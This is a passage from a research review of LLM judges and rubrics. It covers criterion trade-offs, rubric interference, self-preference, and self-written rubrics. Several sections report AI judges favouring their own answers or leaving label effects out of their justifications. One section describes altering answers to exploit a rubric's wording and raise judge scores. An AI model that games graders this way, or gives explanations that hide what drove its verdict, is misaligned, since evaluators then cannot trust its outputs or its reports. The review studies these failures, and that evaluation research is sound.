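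The judge evidently penalized factual errors lightly. But the changes differed in size, since one false fact affects only part of an answer and a sarcastic tone affects all of it. Extreme compression can also make an answer less complete. To compare the weights of style and correctness, researchers would need several degrees of each fault and a common scale for them.

### When the criteria conflict

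Most rubrics list criteria without specifying how to trade them off. An answer that is better on some criteria and worse on none still wins under any set of positive weights. But if each answer is better on at least one criterion, the verdict depends on weights that the rubric doesn't include.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for advice on getting to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The table shows which criteria each answer passes, along with two sets of weights the rubric would allow.

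| Criterion | Answer that passes | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Two judges could agree on every score, follow the rubric and still choose different winners by weighting the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues therefore count a verdict as supported only if the same answer wins under every set of weights the rubric allows. They call choosing a winner without declaring the trade-off it requires "silent value completion".

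Cases where the criteria conflict also reveal how a judge weighs them. If most cases in a test had a clear winner, scores and verdicts would agree closely under almost any policy, including one quite unlike the policy the judge had stated.

### How judges resolve conflicts

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, TradeoffBench, from simple tasks such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Software generated answers that passed or failed five criteria (correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word), so the correct scores were known. In one pair, both answers correctly chose 66 over 11, but the first was too long and the second left out some required facts.

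The six open models that chose winners against an explicit rule had the correct scores from this benchmark. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order of the two answers was swapped, it chose the one that was better on more criteria. In 518 of the 1,345 conflicts, each answer was better on the same number of criteria, and no model chose the same answer in both orders.

A preference for the majority explains only part of the models' behaviour. GLM-4-9B had the highest rate of forbidden choices, but in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts it picked the first answer whichever order the two were shown in. Those choices reflect position rather than a judgement about which criteria matter.

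In another test, the models read the answers themselves and were asked only which was better overall. They chose a winner in at least 96.6% of 849 conflicts. This broke no rule, since they had not been told to withhold a verdict, but it shows that an ordinary prompt rarely reveals when a rubric leaves the winner open. On a similar set of 895 conflicts, even the best-fitting single set of weights failed to reproduce 13% to 32% of a model's choices, depending on the model. Changing the order of the answers reversed or altered many verdicts, so position probably accounts for some of these failures.

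Reasoning nearly eliminated the rule violations, but it didn't remove the need for a trade-off. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of conflicting answers, each in both orders, for a total of 400 cases. When a rule explicitly barred it from choosing a winner, it never chose one. Without a rule for trade-offs, it chose a winner in 176 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice.

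Misreading the answers was not the main cause, since GPT-6.1-sol's own scores showed a conflict in every case and were all correct in 153 of the 176 cases with a winner. Some of the omissions may be due to the response format, since in 52 of them the response contained only the scores and a verdict. The researchers changed the format along with the rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

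GPT-6.1-sol stated its trade-off more often in a separate test on ordinary AI answers, where the prompt allowed explanations. It chose a winner in 36 cases where its own scores conflicted, and explained the trade-off in 29 of them. Stating a trade-off lets readers disagree with it, but doesn't prove that the judge used it.

### Supplying the missing trade-off

A rubric can settle some conflicts without giving exact weights. Suppose it compares two answers on four criteria, each worth between 20% and 40% of the total. An answer that is better on three criteria wins with at least 60% of the weight, because the fourth can count for at most 40%. If each answer is better on two criteria, either could get up to 60%, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

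Pan and colleagues applied this rule to HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and overall. When one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, people's overall choice contradicted their own scores only 0.9% of the time. The rule also gives a winner in 756 conflicts, where one model was better on three criteria and worse on the fourth. People named an overall winner in 723 of these, and they chose the model that was worse on three criteria only 28 times (3.9%).

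People's verdicts therefore usually agree with the majority of their criterion scores in lopsided conflicts. This makes the majority pattern in LLM judges less surprising, though it is still an error for a judge to follow the majority when the prompt forbids it. The agreement doesn't prove that people used the criteria to decide. They may have chosen a favourite first and then rated it highly on most criteria.

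Another way to supply a trade-off is to infer it from examples. For each of 80 human raters in another dataset, MultiPref, Pan and colleagues looked for weights that would reproduce the rater's choices in up to four past conflicts. They found such weights for 78 raters. The weights settled 106 further comparisons in which the rater had a preference, and picked the rater's preferred answer in 90 of them. A few examples can evidently reveal a good deal about someone's priorities, but not enough to settle every conflict correctly.

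The scores matter as much as the rule for combining them. In 2,707 MultiPref comparisons, applying a fixed rule to a rater's own criterion scores contradicted that rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time. Replacing those scores with the average of three other people's scores for the same answers raised the figure to 28.8%. An LLM judge could therefore weigh the criteria exactly as a person wants and still reach different verdicts, because it scores the answers differently on helpfulness or truthfulness.

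### Scoring criteria together or separately

A judge can score all the criteria in one response or score each one in a separate conversation. Scoring them together usually takes less compute, but the score on one criterion can depend on which others are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference.

The study had Qwen3-32B check AI responses in medical conversations against up to ten criteria. When the model scored the criteria together, 88.7% of its verdicts on individual criteria matched those it gave when scoring them separately, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower mainly because a single changed verdict means the conversation no longer counts as a match. At that rate, with nine criteria and changes scattered at random, about 34% of conversations would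 match completely. Repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so noise was not the main cause of the changes.

Interference grew as the list of criteria got longer. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average difference between scoring the criteria together and scoring them separately rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed the scores.

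In one case, the smaller Qwen3-14B judged an answer about business ethics that cited no sources. When it scored each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual accuracy. When it scored these two together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factual accuracy fell to 2. With equal weights, the two changes would cancel out. If factual accuracy counted for 60% and the other criteria for 20% each, the total would fall by 0.4 points.

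Adding a criterion can therefore affect a verdict even if the criterion itself has almost no weight. This matters for judges that write their own criteria for each request, because the meaning of "accuracy" may depend partly on the other criteria in the list.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three newer judges on about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. They also repeated the joint scoring for a tenth of the texts to measure how much the scores changed by chance. The table gives the share of scores that changed and how joint scoring affected agreement with human labels.

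| | Changed between separate and joint scoring (%) | Changed when joint scoring was repeated (%) | Effect of joint scoring on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3 | 13.8 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6 | 7.4 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6 | 12.1 | +0.3 |

Repeating the same method changed more than half as many scores as switching methods did, so a comparison without the repeat would greatly overstate interference. On the texts that the judges scored again, the share of scores that changed was 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points higher with a switch than with a repeat, in the order of the table. All three differences were statistically significant. However, the separate and joint runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could have contributed to the differences.

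Joint scoring slightly improved the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the gains came from essays by English learners. Without those essays, none of the three judges was significantly more accurate with either method. Joint scores that differ from separate ones are therefore not necessarily worse, and considering related criteria together may sometimes help a judge detect something relevant.

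Training can make joint scores more like separate ones. In the study of rubric interference, models were trained to score criteria together using the analysis they would have written for each one alone. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers that received the same joint and separate scores on every criterion rose from 22% to 59%. The training did not reliably make the judges more accurate. On the medical conversations, agreement between the trained models' joint scores and those of GPT-4.1 changed by between −4.2 and +2.9 points.

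Separate scoring also allows a stronger test of whether a verdict follows from the criteria. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, the judge wrote its scores and verdict in one response, so both could reflect an impression specific to that response. Scores from separate conversations can predict the verdict only to the extent that the judge evaluates the answers consistently across conversations. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria separately, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of models stayed much the same. They did not report whether separate scores predicted individual verdicts any better or worse.

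## Do stated criteria keep out cues that should not count?

One reason people write criteria first is to stop irrelevant cues from affecting the verdict. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends scoring with a rubric if a confident tone sways the judge, and adding criteria that penalise unnecessary length if the judge prefers long answers. In experiments on people, evaluators who committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's sex did not discriminate, which suggests the approach may also help models.

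To test whether this works, a researcher has to change only the unwanted cue. The imaginary hiring model could judge the same application twice, once with an average school and once with a famous one. It would then judge both versions again with criteria that leave out the school. If prestige has a logistic weight of 0.6, the famous school raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 65%. If the criteria halve that weight, the chance rises only to 57%.

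A shift in percentage points can mislead, though. Suppose the criteria leave the weight on prestige at 0.6 but make the model stricter, so that the applicant from the average school has a 5% chance. The famous school now raises that chance only to 9%, so prestige seems to have lost most of its influence. Comparing odds avoids this problem, because the famous school multiplies the odds by 1.8 in both cases. Criteria might also make the model more consistent, which would increase the effect of every cue. The researcher should therefore also vary a relevant cue, such as the skill test, and check whether prestige has lost influence relative to it.

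Most experiments on unwanted cues state criteria in every condition, so they can show that a cue affects judgments but not whether the criteria weakened its effect. Tapwal and colleagues included a condition without criteria and found that naming criteria increased judges' preference for padded summaries. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Rubrics Carry the Standard*) and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Curse of Knowledge*) also included such a condition.

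### Judges that favour their own answers

LLM judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether they still do this when a program can check every criterion. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers on two benchmarks. One has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. The other has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judges had to say whether the code would pass each test.

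The researchers measured how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, eight of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. On the simpler instructions, eleven were above 1, but most only slightly, and the difference was statistically significant for only two judges.

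GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so a few errors could produce its very large ratio. A strong model's failures may also be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four groups.

This check does not rule out another explanation. A model that misunderstands a problem will write faulty code, and may repeat the misunderstanding when it judges that code. It would then accept its own mistakes without favouring itself, because it would accept the same mistake from another model just as readily. Simple instructions such as avoiding commas are hard to misunderstand, which may be why self-preference was weaker there.

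The researchers also used HealthBench, a benchmark with 48,562 criteria for judging medical answers. No program can check these criteria, so they took the majority vote of five large models as the correct verdict. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by more than 4. The two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on other models'. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. Criteria that require more interpretation may therefore leave more room for unwanted cues.

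Pombal and colleagues had judges use the same criteria in two evaluation formats. The judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers than when they checked each answer against the criteria, so the difference comes from the format. Even exact criteria didn't eliminate self-preference, but the experiment can't show whether they reduced it, because every condition included criteria.

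### Labels that judges don't mention

In *The Silent Judge*, labels giving a date or a type of author changed the verdicts, but the justifications didn't mention them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended this test to six kinds of label and six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The researchers measured how much the swap changed the judge's choices and how often its explanations mentioned the label.

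The table shows the results for one judge, Qwen3-235B. A positive shift means that the judge favoured the first label in the row.

| Labels compared | Shift, factual answers (points) | Label mentioned, factual answers (%) | Shift, stories (points) | Label mentioned, stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Human or LLM author | 7 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Old or young author | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
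| Black or white author | −3 | 46 | 5 | 4 |

The judge often mentioned the author's ethnicity when explaining its choices between factual answers, although the ethnicity label hardly affected them. It never mentioned the author's age, which did affect them. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date, although it moved GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points.

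Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect on any judge, much as protected attributes gained no weight when models read a description of a bank's policy. The largest shift came from calling one story's author educated and the other's uneducated, which moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. The model mentioned education in 13% of its explanations.

Some of these labels could be useful evidence. An expert is more likely to be right than a stranger, and a science answer from 1950 may be out of date, so a judge that can't check the facts has a reason to consider the label. That reason doesn't explain the results for stories, where the labels had more influence on average (23 points, compared with 18 for factual answers).

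The prompt told every judge to consider "correctness and clarity", so these two broad criteria didn't stop the labels from influencing the judges' choices. But Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test judges without the criteria, and the labels might have had more or less influence then. A criterion such as correctness could encourage a judge to trust the expert. The judges also wrote their explanations after choosing, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had to write criteria first. All six judges are now old models, and newer ones may respond differently.

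### Cues that come from the rubric

Whether a cue is unwanted depends partly on the rubric, since some rubrics list style as a criterion and others don't. But a rubric also has features that should never affect a verdict, such as how it numbers its score levels. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so that excellent was 1 instead of 5. They converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the old ones. Because judges sometimes change their scores even when the rubric stays the same, the researchers also had each judge repeat the original scoring.

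Gemma 4 31B gave a set of summaries the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the original scoring, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement was lower after the reversal than after a repeat in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them.

A judge could produce this result by occasionally reverting to the usual scale, where higher numbers are better, even if its assessment of the answer stayed the same. Even so, the numbering can change which model ranks first, as it did for two of the seven judges on one benchmark. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores also depend on where each score level appears in the prompt and on the order of the criteria. Every condition in Kim and colleagues' study included a rubric, so the study identifies a new source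 of error but doesn't compare it with the errors a judge makes without a rubric.

The wording of criteria also predicts verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes classifiers that used only the text of a criterion, not the answer, to predict whether a judge had passed the answer. They did better than chance, even after the researchers allowed for one verdict being more common than the other.

A perfectly accurate judge could produce the same pattern. Most answers will meet a criterion that asks for a polite tone, and far fewer will meet one that asks for an exact drug dose, so the wording would predict correct verdicts too. It would be more worrying if the wording predicted the judge's mistakes. Because differences in difficulty might explain the result, the researchers also had a model write one answer that met a criterion and another that violated it. The judge gave the expected opposite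 verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Both the judge and the model that wrote the answers were small, and some of the pairs may not have differed as intended.

A rubric can also give weight to something the task did not require. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models judge reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud computing systems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 yes-or-no checks for each system, and one of the researchers wrote six. A report had to satisfy every check to pass. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, 95.8% of the correct reports passed with the researcher's checks and 4.2% with Opus's. Nearly all the checks that wrongly failed a report required extra content, such as advice on how to fix the weakness.

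This experiment did include verdicts without criteria, and in those all three judges passed every correct report. So no correct report failed for lacking advice until Opus's criteria required it. Part of the problem was the rule that a report had to pass every check, even unnecessary ones. With another set of Opus's checks, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

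### Cues that the list leaves out

Criteria could also make a judge overlook things that should count. In a survey of rubric research, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*) warn that naming what judges should attend to can "license them to ignore everything else".

The risk depends on how the criteria are turned into a verdict. If a formula adds up the scores, anything missing from the list counts only if it affects the score on a listed criterion. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a code change that violates a requirement missing from the rubric. The violation goes uncounted even if the judge assesses every written criterion correctly. A judge that gives an overall verdict could still count such a violation if it detects it.

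Asgari and colleagues tested how the checks handle omissions by adding to each system a real weakness that the people who wrote the checks didn't know about, so that a previously correct report now left out something important. All 12 of these reports passed the six human-written checks but failed a different rubric, because it included an open check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus had added this check after seeing 36 reports along with the correct verdict for each.

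These results don't show that the closed list caused the judges to overlook the missing weakness, because Asgari and colleagues report no verdicts without criteria for these 12 reports. They do report such verdicts for other reports that left out a weakness the human-written checks covered. Without criteria, the three judges passed between 75% and 100% of those reports, so they often missed or excused omissions even when they had no list. With the human-written checks, Sonnet gave all of those reports a failing verdict. The list clearly drew the judge's attention to what was on it, but there's little sign that the judge would have looked for other omissions without it.

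Models may also tend to remove open-ended checks or make them specific. When Asgari and colleagues asked Opus to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguity, it deleted the open check for nearly every system, calling it vague in one of its notes. After four rounds of review, the rubric caught three of the 12 reports in one run and one in another. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of the weaknesses it expected, and that version caught three. A judge that writes its own criteria might also favor specific questions, since they are easier to answer than open ones.

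Li and colleagues tried to exploit gaps in rubrics by having a model alter pieces of creative writing in ways the rubric didn't cover. Depending on the judge, scores rose by at least half a point for 15% to 29% of the altered texts, compared with 4% to 19% in a baseline without alterations. In role-playing dialogues, where the rubric specified exact deductions for each fault, the alterations made little difference with three of the judges but made such rises about twice as common as in the baseline with the two reasoning models. These tests didn't include judging without a rubric, so the alterations might have raised scores just as often without one.

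### Ordinary and adversarial answers

An adversarial answer is designed to mislead the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced 319 pairs in which the worse answer departs from the user's instruction but often looks better on the surface. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that adversarial answers can also score highly by exploiting a rubric's wording, even when the rubric predicts people's preferences between ordinary answers.

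Chen and colleagues state in their survey that rubrics raise accuracy on ordinary samples and lower it on adversarial ones, and that this reversal would not occur if judges gave a single overall verdict. They cite no study for this claim, but the likely source is the main experiment by Li and colleagues, which used 1,056 pairs of answers on 12 kinds of task, such as coding and translation. A model wrote a rubric for the judges. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubric to alter the worse answer in each pair so that judges would rate it more highly, under instructions to preserve the answer's meaning.

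The table shows how often six judges scored the better answer higher, with and without the rubric.

| | Original answers, no rubric (%) | Original answers, rubric (%) | Altered answers, no rubric (%) | Altered answers, rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
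| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

On average, the rubric raised accuracy on the original answers by 1.0 point and lowered it on the altered ones by the same amount. The study has all four conditions, so it allows the comparison described for the hiring model. Altering the answers lowered the judges' accuracy by an average of 1.9 points without the rubric and 3.9 points with it. The rubric therefore seems to have made the judges more vulnerable to the alterations.

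But the effects are small. One percentage point is about 11 of the 1,056 pairs, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. All six judges did worse on the altered answers when they had the rubric, but they judged the same answers, so their results are not independent. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, losing 7.3 points with the rubric and 3.9 without it. It had also written the alterations, so self-preference may have contributed.

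Some altered answers might have deserved a higher score. If a sensible rubric asks for an example and GPT-4o-mini adds one, the answer may have improved, despite the instruction to preserve its meaning. A judge that now prefers the altered answer would be marked wrong only because the researchers kept the original label.

The comparison also puts the rubric at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o-mini designed the alterations to exploit it, and the other judges weren't given a rubric. An attack on overall impressions, using a confident tone or extra length, might have misled those judges more than the ones with a rubric. The study therefore doesn't support the survey's claim that overall verdicts are immune to this kind of reversal. To find out which kind of judging is more robust, researchers would need to test both against both kinds of attack.

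Criteria that a judge writes anew for each case should be harder to exploit, because nobody can read them in advance. But this gives little protection if the criteria are easy to guess, and another copy of the same model could probably guess them well.

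## Does writing a rubric first make a model a better judge?

Most studies of self-written rubrics measure how often a judge agrees with people or with known answers, and don't estimate its weights. But a judge can become more accurate without changing the relative weights of its cues. Suppose the imaginary hiring model's weights of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6 are right, so an applicant deserves a yes whenever the weighted total is above zero. If the three cues are independent and normally distributed, the model makes the right decision about 73% of the time. If writing criteria doubled every weight, it would be right about 83% of the time, although each cue's share of the total would stay the same.

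Reweighting can also leave accuracy unchanged. If experience and school prestige were equally good signs of a strong applicant, a model that gave them weights of 0.9 and 0.3 could swap the weights and be right just as often. A rubric might help a judge detect things, such as bugs in a piece of code, without changing how much weight it gives them.

### Consistency within and between models

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, tested whether models can write rubrics and apply them consistently, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, read a task description and wrote about five to eight criteria, each with a definition and a scale. The models then scored texts on each criterion, once with only the rubric and once with scored examples added.

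Averaged over the five models, the correlation between the two rounds of scoring was 0.81 for news summaries, 0.78 for AI assistants' answers, 0.68 for conversations and 0.56 for summaries of biomedical articles. Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own rubrics consistently, but less reliably when the task requires factual knowledge. The low correlation for biomedical summaries supports the claim about factual knowledge. News summaries had the highest correlation and support that claim only when measured by percentage agreement. The two rounds agreed on 63% of scores for news summaries, compared with about 75% for conversations and assistants' answers.

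Each model agreed with itself much more than with other models. The models also had trouble matching people on factual tasks. When they used human-written rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and assistants' answers, about 0.5 for news summaries, and less than 0.3 for biomedical summaries.

The experiment had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show that writing one made the models more consistent. The models also scored each criterion separately, so we don't know how much each one would have counted in an overall verdict.

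### Self-written and human rubrics

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, did include judging without a rubric. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers selected to be difficult. They kept a pair only if the request was complex, the worse answer looked better on the surface (for example, by being at least 1.5 times as long), or judge models made reasoning errors.

For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric. Seven judges then chose between the answers in three ways: immediately, after writing their own rubric from the request alone, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often they chose the answer people preferred.

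| | No rubric (%) | Self-written rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge did better with its own rubric, but five of the seven gained less than 5 points. The smallest gain was 1.6 points, or about 18 pairs.

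DeepSeek's improvement is the most relevant to whether a rubric changes how a model weighs evidence. Without a rubric, it did worse than guessing, probably because length and polish misled it. If the rubric had only made it more consistent, its accuracy would normally have fallen further below 50%, because it would have made the same mistakes more reliably. Its accuracy instead rose to 57.8%, which suggests that it gave surface cues less weight relative to the quality of the answers.

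But the improvement may come from writing out reasoning before judging, rather than from the rubric itself. The judges without a rubric had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning first, while those with one wrote out criteria and checked both answers against them.

*Support Vector Rubrics* is a useful comparison because it uses the same 1,147 pairs but lets judges without a rubric reason at length. In the condition with self-written rubrics, the judge first identifies the type of task, outlines what a strong answer would need and considers how answers might fail. It then writes four to seven criteria. In a second step, it decides for each criterion whether each answer passes and which answer is better, then picks an overall winner. It may use only these criteria, but it decides how to combine them.

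| | No rubric (%) | Self-written rubric (%) | Effect of self-written rubric (points) | Learned criteria and weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 | 82.4 |

Two judges did better with their own rubrics and three did worse, and the averages were almost identical, at 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one. GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points from its own rubric in the first table but lost 4.3 in the second, mainly because its accuracy without a rubric was 40.2% in the first and 56.1% in the second. Reasoning may explain that difference, but the prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* also told judges not to let length influence them. That instruction is itself a supplied criterion, and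 a useful one on a benchmark where the worse answer is often longer.

Self-written rubrics did more harm on ordinary benchmarks. Across 12 categories from three other tests, GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.5%. It improved in only two categories, one of which tested whether answers followed precise instructions, which are easy to turn into a checklist. *Support Vector Rubrics* attributes the general decline to criteria that override the judge's overall impression without being more precise. Forbidding the judge to consider anything outside its rubric probably contributed.

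### What the human rubrics add

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over self-written ones, far more than self-written rubrics usually gained over using no rubric. Much of this improvement seems to come from knowing what the request requires. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to say that information was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric covered whether the arithmetic was right, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

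The human rubric therefore gives the judge part of the solution. The verdict may change because the judge's input now includes the fact that the interest rate is missing, even if the judge always gave honesty a lot of weight.

Self-written rubrics often lack such criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. More than half of each method's criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes models' rubrics as sensible but generic, and improves them by showing the model examples of rubrics for similar requests. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) also draws on earlier evaluations. Revising its draft criteria raised accuracy by 3.2 points, though the share of human criteria it recovered rose only from 44.6% to 46.0%. Having a few criteria that are more specific may matter more than covering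 more of the human criteria.

More computation did not make up for the missing criteria. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rubrics that GPT-4o-mini sampled from 4 to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Repeatedly revising a single rubric didn't help either. But increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

Even with human rubrics, judges sometimes weighed the criteria differently than people intended. One request required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that neither answer met the quarterback requirement, then chose the one that satisfied four of the five criteria. As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the judge counted criteria when it had no rule for trading them off.

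Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how a self-written rubric changed the probability that a judge gave to the correct answer. Their judges were Tulu 3 and Qwen3, models with 8 billion parameters each, which they had trained to reason before choosing. Most rubrics changed the probability very little.

Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics or the rubrics were unhelpful. They sampled five rubrics for each pair of answers, had GPT-5 grade each rubric's quality, and selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one bad one. Qwen3's accuracy on these pairs was 61.0% without a rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. Tulu 3 showed the same pattern.

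The experiment shows that a rubric's content can change a judge's verdicts, but it exaggerates how much a judge would gain from simply writing better criteria. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other one, so a rubric was rated "good" partly because it pointed to the correct verdict.

### Models trained to write criteria first

A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes stating criteria before scoring as a recent trend in these models. Training a model to write criteria could make them more useful than prompting alone would.

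In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had models write their own criteria, which they call principles, without any special training. On difficult chat questions, this barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy (76.1% to 75.9%) but raised Gemma 2 27B's from 59.1% to 64.0%. Both models did slightly worse on questions about following instructions. The researchers then kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led it to the correct verdict. With these, accuracy on the chat questions rose to 77.8% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for Gemma, though choosing principles by their results gives them an obvious advantage.

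They then trained Gemma 2 27B to read a request and its answers, write principles, criticise each answer and score it from 1 to 10. The training rewarded the model when it gave the best answer the highest score. The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM, averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks with the principles and 67.5% without them.

Some of that difference could come from the extra text, since writing principles lets the model do more computation before it scores the answers. When the researchers had the model score every answer eight times and added up the scores, it reached 70.6% with principles and 68.0% without. A single run with principles also beat eight runs without them, so repeated sampling is not a substitute for the principles. But the researchers included no condition with unrelated text, and the model wrote its principles after reading the answers, so it could have tailored them.

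Kawabata and Sugawara trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| | Tulu 3 8B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same judge with an untrained model's rubric | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Same judge with a larger model's rubric | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Trained to write and assess rubrics | 58.3 | 78.5 |

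Their method generates about 2.5 times as much text as judging without a rubric. To compensate, they let the judge without a rubric vote over 2.5 times as many runs. The method still led by about 2 to 3 points on the benchmark used for this test, so the amount of text does not explain its advantage. Extra training might explain it, because the judge that used rubrics was trained on about 14,000 examples and the other judge on 5,000.

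The larger model's rubrics raised Tulu 3's accuracy by 15 points. A larger model may understand a request better and pass on some of that understanding in its rubric, as the human annotators seem to have done.

In *RM-R1*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), the model also assigns weights to its criteria and justifies them before comparing two answers. The reinforcement learning stage rewards only the final choice. A model that gave accuracy a weight of 60% but chose based on style would earn the same reward for a correct choice as one that followed its weights, so this stage does not directly reward following them.

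The best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier model that Chen and colleagues tested. Some of its largest improvements in accuracy were in maths (from 73% to 91.8%) and coding (from 63% to 74.1%). The prompt tells the model to solve such problems itself instead of writing a rubric, so rubrics are unlikely to explain those improvements.

*RewardAnything* (2025) reports that a reward model was less accurate when it was trained and used without principles. But the principles it normally used came from the prompt, so the result concerns criteria given to the model rather than criteria it wrote.

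### Combining the criteria by formula

Another approach is to have the model judge each criterion and let a program calculate the verdict:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

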